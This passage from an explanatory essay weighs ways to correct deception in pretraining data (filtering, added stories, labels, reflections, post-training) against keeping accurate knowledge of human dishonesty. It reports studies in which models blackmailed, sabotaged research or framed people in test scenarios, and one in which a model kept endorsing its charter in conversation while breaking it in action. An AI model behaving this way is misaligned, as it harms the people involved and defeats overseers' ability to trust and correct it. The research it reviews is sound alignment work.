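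An honest accountant can know how common tax evasion is, and a single model could in principle be honest while accurately predicting how often people deceive. In practice, training for one aim can damage the other. Shapira and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at predicting how people behave in long games, and they tested whether different prompts would help. In bargaining and negotiation games, base models still predicted better in 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked what a human would do, and in 100 of 106 when it gave the model a selfish role. Asking an assistant to describe people as they are evidently doesn't undo what it learned in post-training about how they should behave. Giving it real rates, such as how often people reject a low offer, might help more.

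### Removing text

Deleting passages about deception is the most direct correction, but experiments with other harmful text suggest that it could backfire. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. After post-training, they trained the models a little more on school maths problems, because even harmless extra training can weaken a model's safeguards. The model pretrained on all the pages then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the model pretrained only on pages with a score of 0.

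Maini and colleagues think the second model never learned how to respond to harmful material because it had never seen any. Its training text was also less varied, which could partly explain why it did worse.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared four training schedules for models of the same size. Three added rewritten harmful pages and examples of refusals, starting at different points, while the fourth used only safe text throughout. Before post-training, the fourth schedule produced the least safe model. Because the other three all included the added material, the comparison doesn't show whether safe text alone is worse than an ordinary corpus.

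Removing text has worked better for a narrower subject. The models that Tice and colleagues trained without most discussion of AI made fewer misaligned choices. But pages about AI are much easier to find than deception. A filter would catch court reports and fraud-prevention manuals, which describe deception honestly, and miss fake hotel reviews that nobody has exposed. Successful lies could then make up a larger share of the deceptive text that remains.

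Filtering also has little effect when there is little to remove. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested this on 1,000 ordinary assistant conversations by removing the 244 that seemed most likely to cause misbehaviour. Its measure of misalignment fell by about 0.011 for one model and by less than 0.003 for the other three, which is close to random variation. These conversations were for training after pretraining, but a deception filter would likewise have little to remove from the recipes and repair manuals in a web corpus.

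### What a model loses without bad examples

On an AI safety forum, one user asked whether developers could train a model only on characters who are reasonably honest, leaving out *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, John le Carré's spy novels and true stories of conspiracies. The same user then objected that a model with no notion of deceit would be easy to manipulate. If officials told it that everyone in their country found life unbearable and wanted a quick death, it might believe them and help.

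No real filter would remove every sign of dishonesty. The corpus would still mention locks, receipts and passwords, which make little sense in a world without dishonest people. A more realistic danger is that training on the filtered text would teach the model that swindlers exist but not how any particular swindle works.

The best evidence that bad examples can be useful concerns toxic language, such as insults and slurs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it became at recognising toxic language. It also produced more toxic language, at least until the researchers tried to correct this.

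The table compares a model trained only on clean text with one whose training text was 10% 4chan. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more toxic output. "Steering" means adjusting the model's internal activity while it writes to make its output less toxic.

| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
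| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model whose training data included 4chan started out more toxic than the one trained without it, but was less toxic after every kind of correction. Strong steering, however, made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and rose again above that.

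Li and colleagues argue that a model has more concepts to represent than it has room for, so rare concepts share space with others. If a model has seen little toxic text, suppressing toxicity also disturbs unrelated concepts. More examples give toxicity a clearer representation of its own, which makes it easier to suppress separately. Tice and colleagues suggest something similar for text about misbehaving AI.

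The results may not carry over to deception. A slur is toxic wherever it appears, but "I posted the cheque on Monday" is a lie only if the speaker didn't post it. Ordinary web text also contains plenty of deception already, so the experiment gives little reason to add more, though it does give a reason not to remove all of it.

Training a model on text about deception is not enough to make it good at detecting lies. GPT-3.5 was presumably trained on thousands of stories about liars, yet it detected only about 1% of lies when researchers asked it a neutral question.

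### Adding text

Adding honest examples avoids the loss of knowledge that comes with removing deceptive ones, but it takes far more text. Suppose that 5.4% of the exchanges in a corpus involve deception and a developer wants to lower this to 3%. The developer could remove about 2.5% of all exchanges, or nearly half of the deceptive ones. Reaching 3% by adding honest exchanges instead would take 80 new ones for every 100 already in the corpus. For a corpus of three trillion tokens, that could mean adding more than two trillion tokens of honest exchanges.

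Stating the rates outright would probably cost less. Kumar and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about AI users with extra text, only 1% of which described those users as exploitative. It did so partly by stating this as a general fact. If a false generalisation can have that effect, articles that report true ones, such as how often people return lost wallets, might also work. That would improve accuracy without making the corpus unrealistically positive, though nobody seems to have tried it.

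Changing a model's character may also take much less text. One forum proposal is for developers to filter out most writing about AI safety and hostile AI, then generate millions of stories in which AI systems help and protect people. Other forum users objected to the filtering, though their objections don't apply to the stories. They argued that a model that had never read about AI risks would be a poor adviser on them and might not understand why people object to certain behaviour by AI.

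Kutasov and colleagues tested such stories on versions of Claude. They trained a base model further on artificial documents, including clearly fictional stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. A large set of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, constitution documents improved several measures of the model's behaviour, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good answers.

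Stories can include a character's reasons, which a transcript of good behaviour may leave out. Kutasov and colleagues used narration to describe how the AI reached its decisions, and some stories showed it setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. The researchers are unsure whether these details mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that the effects of added documents can be fragile. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers choose ships for trading runs. They trained a model with roughly 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest ship led to the same decision. When the two later conflicted,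 the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

In another run, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher put profit before the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

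These results may be compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the effect of documents lasted. Their later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced the documents, while the 164 examples worked against them. If so, text about honest AI might help when later training also rewards honesty, but not when it rewards even a few lies. Ambiguous rewards may also be a problem. In one version of the experiment with reinforcement learning, the charter documents made a difference of only 8 percentage points, even though the examples fitted both motives.

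The effect of added text also carries over only partly to new situations. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. The largest model followed these two rules 53% of the time after training on the charter documents, compared with 19% after training on unrelated text. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them. Examples of an assistant admitting a mistake may therefore help more than a statement that good assistants are honest.

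All of these documents were about AI systems, so adding more examples of ordinary human honesty to a corpus might have a different effect on a model's character, or none.

### Labelling and rewriting text

Labels let a model learn from bad text without treating it as an example to follow. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code in the training data, based on an automatic score. The model learned what tends to follow each marker, so the researchers started with the "good" marker when they used the model to generate text.

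The experiments trained tiny models (124 million parameters) on three tasks, which were avoiding toxic language, personal information and badly formatted code. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the average score of the model's output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with markers. Adding markers only late in training was less effective. Removing bad documents also worked well, but it damaged the model's general abilities on two of the three tasks, while the models trained with markers mostly kept theirs.

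An example with invented numbers shows how labels could work for deception. Suppose 5% of passages depict deception. A classifier marks 80% of these as bad, and also marks 2% of the honest passages as bad by mistake. Among the passages marked good, the share that depict deception is then

0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 1.1%.

About 68% of the examples marked bad contain deception. The model can learn this rate and the rate among examples marked good, while the rate across the whole corpus stays at 5%. Labels could therefore serve both aims, since the developer can use the "good" marker when the model speaks for itself and leave it out when the model predicts what other people will do.

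The classifier would need more context than Korbak and colleagues' did. It would work best on fiction, where lies are usually revealed, and worst on convincing fakes. It would mark those fakes as good, and the model would learn from them as examples of good text.

Maini and colleagues also rewrote harmful pages. For example, they turned a web page about postcards of lynchings into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They used the most harmful pages to make dialogues in which someone refuses a dangerous request, and then "moral education" articles about why such requests are harmful. The table shows the results as they added each kind of text.

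| Training data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---:|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers in harmful text | about 8% |

The last step also had the model compare several possible continuations at each point as it wrote and drop those most likely to lead to a warning marker. When the researchers introduced the markers only in post-training, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests.

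These figures measure how often a model helps someone do harm, not how often it lies. A model could refuse to write a phishing email and still mislead a user about whether it had finished a task. Rewriting training data can also make it less accurate. If every story about a swindle is rewritten as a lesson about honesty, the model may learn that swindles usually end with an explanation of why they were wrong.

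*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by leaving the original text unchanged and adding a short first-person reflection, based on a written constitution, to about 10% of the documents in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless. Minder and colleagues say the document shows the model what the world is like, while the reflection shows what the assistant values. This separates accuracy from character more clearly than any of the other methods.

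The method was tested with moral dilemmas, some involving deception. In one, an AI discovers that researchers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug, and can report this or hide it so that patients keep the drug. The model trained on reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without them. Filtering out the harmful documents, or adding reflections only near the end of pretraining, did not produce a similar improvement. The models trained with early reflections also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest.

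In tests on a smaller model, adherence to the constitution barely improved when the reflections were in the third person, or when the model read the harmful documents without learning to predict them. The improvement on the dilemmas also depended on post-training with similar reflections, and it was only about 2 points in the smaller model. Minder and colleagues find the larger gain in the larger model encouraging, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and even the larger model had only 3 billion parameters. They also measured which option each model assigned a higher probability, not what it did during a real task.

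It is unclear when developers should introduce such material. Sam and colleagues found that models were often safest when rewritten pages and refusals first appeared 20 to 60% of the way through pretraining. Starting at the beginning was usually better when the model avoided warning markers as it wrote. Minder and colleagues found that starting early worked better for the moral dilemmas, but reflections added late were enough to help a model resist attempts to get round its safeguards.

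### Relying on later training

Developers could instead leave the pretraining corpus as it is and train the model's character afterwards. *Alignment By Default?*, an essay by the Cosmos Institute, gives a reason to think this could work. Human text is full of moral judgements, even when it describes bad behaviour. For example, someone who makes an excuse admits that there is a standard and asks not to be held to it. A model that predicts excuses well has learned something about that standard. On this view, post-training selects good behaviour that the model has already learned about, and doesn't have to create it.

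The essay also concedes that models inherit people's faults, such as cutting corners under pressure. Knowing a standard is different from following it, since an actor can play a saint and a villain equally well. The argument therefore supports keeping a wide range of human text but doesn't show that the mix is harmless.

Kutasov and colleagues provide the best evidence that later training can work. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well lowered that rate only to 15%. When the AI's answers in the training scenarios also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

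Training on conversations in which the assistant gave careful advice about a user's dilemma was even more efficient. In each one, the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on roughly 85 million tokens of scenarios like those in the test, reducing misbehaviour to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite the answers to fit its constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

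This is encouraging if the goal is an honest model that still knows about dishonest people. The advice conversations describe users who are tempted to break rules, so the model can learn how to respond to temptation without concluding that people are never tempted. However, the scenarios cover only a few kinds of misconduct, and Kutasov and colleagues say that this training wouldn't replace good rewards. If later training rewards a model for claiming that unfinished work is complete, a few million tokens of ethical advice may not be enough to keep it honest.

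The effects of later training can also wear off. In Maini and colleagues' tests, ordinary post-training made all the models refuse nearly every harmful request. After further training on maths, the ordinarily pretrained model's compliance rate almost quadrupled, while the models with safety material in their pretraining data changed much less. When Minder and colleagues continued training on chemistry text, every model did worse on the moral dilemmas, but those trained on reflections from the start still did better than the others. Mixing in a small amount of the original safety training restored most of the lost performance, so developers who rely on later training may only need to repeat some of it.

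### Arguments for and against correction

The strongest argument for correcting the data is that nobody chose the mix of behaviour it depicts. Journalists and novelists wrote for human readers rather than to train a language model, so developers have no particular reason to preserve that mix. Developers already change it whenever they filter for quality.

The amount of deception in a training corpus isn't necessarily harmful just because nobody chose it. Nobody has counted it either, so a correction could make the corpus less accurate. Suppose a developer assumes that text depicts deception twice as often as it occurs, and halves the amount. If text actually depicted deception 0.9 times as often as it occurs, the correction lowers that ratio to about 0.45. White lies may well be underrepresented in this way, because people rarely bother to write them down. A developer who only wants an honest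 model doesn't need this count, because how much an assistant should lie doesn't depend on how often people do.

Supporters also point out that correction requires little additional text. Minder and colleagues' reflections added 0.55% to the training text, and Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI made up about 1%. Generating this text takes computing power, but developers already produce artificial training data on a much larger scale. However, these amounts are for changing a model's character, and diluting the deception in a corpus with honest examples could require far more text.

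Another objection is that someone has to decide what good conduct is. *Positive Alignment* (2026) recommends adding ethical traditions from many cultures, so that the data don't just reflect "the median view of AI researchers in San Francisco". But even with more traditions included, someone would still have to choose among them. For example, using a classifier that labels the white lie "Madam is not at home" as bad means taking a side on whether polite fictions are wrong, and people disagree about that both within and between cultures. Leaving the corpus alone doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives more weight to whoever writes the most.

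The objection is weaker when the aim is accuracy. People who disagree about whether it is wrong to keep a lost wallet can still agree on how many people returned one.

Finally, correction may be unnecessary because current models already judge people charitably. They attribute fewer hostile motives to a whistleblower than human readers do, and some classify most fake hotel reviews as genuine. Adding thousands of stories about honest strangers could make such models even easier to fool. Supporters of correction could reply that the base model may be more suspicious of people and that post-training hides this, but there is little evidence of that so far. The objection applies only to changing what models expect of people, not to making models more honest, because a model that expects honesty from people can still lie to them.

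### Two assistants with different needs

Suppose an insurer uses one assistant to screen claims for fraud, and an employer uses another to advise staff about disputes with colleagues. 10% of the claims are fraudulent, and 2% of the colleagues staff ask about have lied about the dispute. Each assistant detects a date that doesn't fit the rest of the story, which is five times as likely to appear if someone is lying.

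For the insurer, the odds of fraud rise from 10:90 to 50:90, a probability of about 36%. For the employer, the odds of a lie rise from 2:98 to 10:98, a probability of about 9%. The table compares these results with what both assistants would conclude if they had learned a single rate of 6% from a corrected corpus.

| | Fraud screener | Workplace adviser |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real share of liars | 10% | 2% |
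| Chance of a lie after the clue, using the real share | 36% | 9% |
| Chance of a lie after the clue, using 6% for both | 24% | 24% |

If the insurer sends every claim above 30% to an investigator, it would not investigate this one using the single rate. With the same rate, the workplace adviser's estimate of the chance that the colleague lied would be more than twice as high as it should be. Raising the rate would make the insurer's estimates more accurate and the adviser's less accurate, and lowering it would do the opposite. The harm from a mistake also differs, since an unnecessary investigation may waste an afternoon, while a false accusation could ruin a working relationship.

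Giving each assistant the rate of deception for its own job would be better. Developers would have to check that the assistant uses the rate, since GPT-4.1 mostly ignored the stated share of fakes when it judged hotel reviews. They could instead ask the model only how strongly a clue suggests a lie, and have ordinary software combine the answer with the rate. The rates are also hard to estimate, because an insurer's records include only the fraud it discovered, and a workplace adviser usually hears one side of the dispute.

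However, both assistants should be equally honest. The screener shouldn't invent a reason for rejecting a claim, and the adviser shouldn't promise confidentiality that the employer won't respect. Developers can train every model to be honest, whatever rate of deception it needs to expect. They may also need to change the pretraining data if it leaves a model so suspicious that evidence no longer changes its judgments, as happened with Kumar and colleagues' copies trained on exploitative users. Telling such a model that 98% of colleagues are honest might make no difference.
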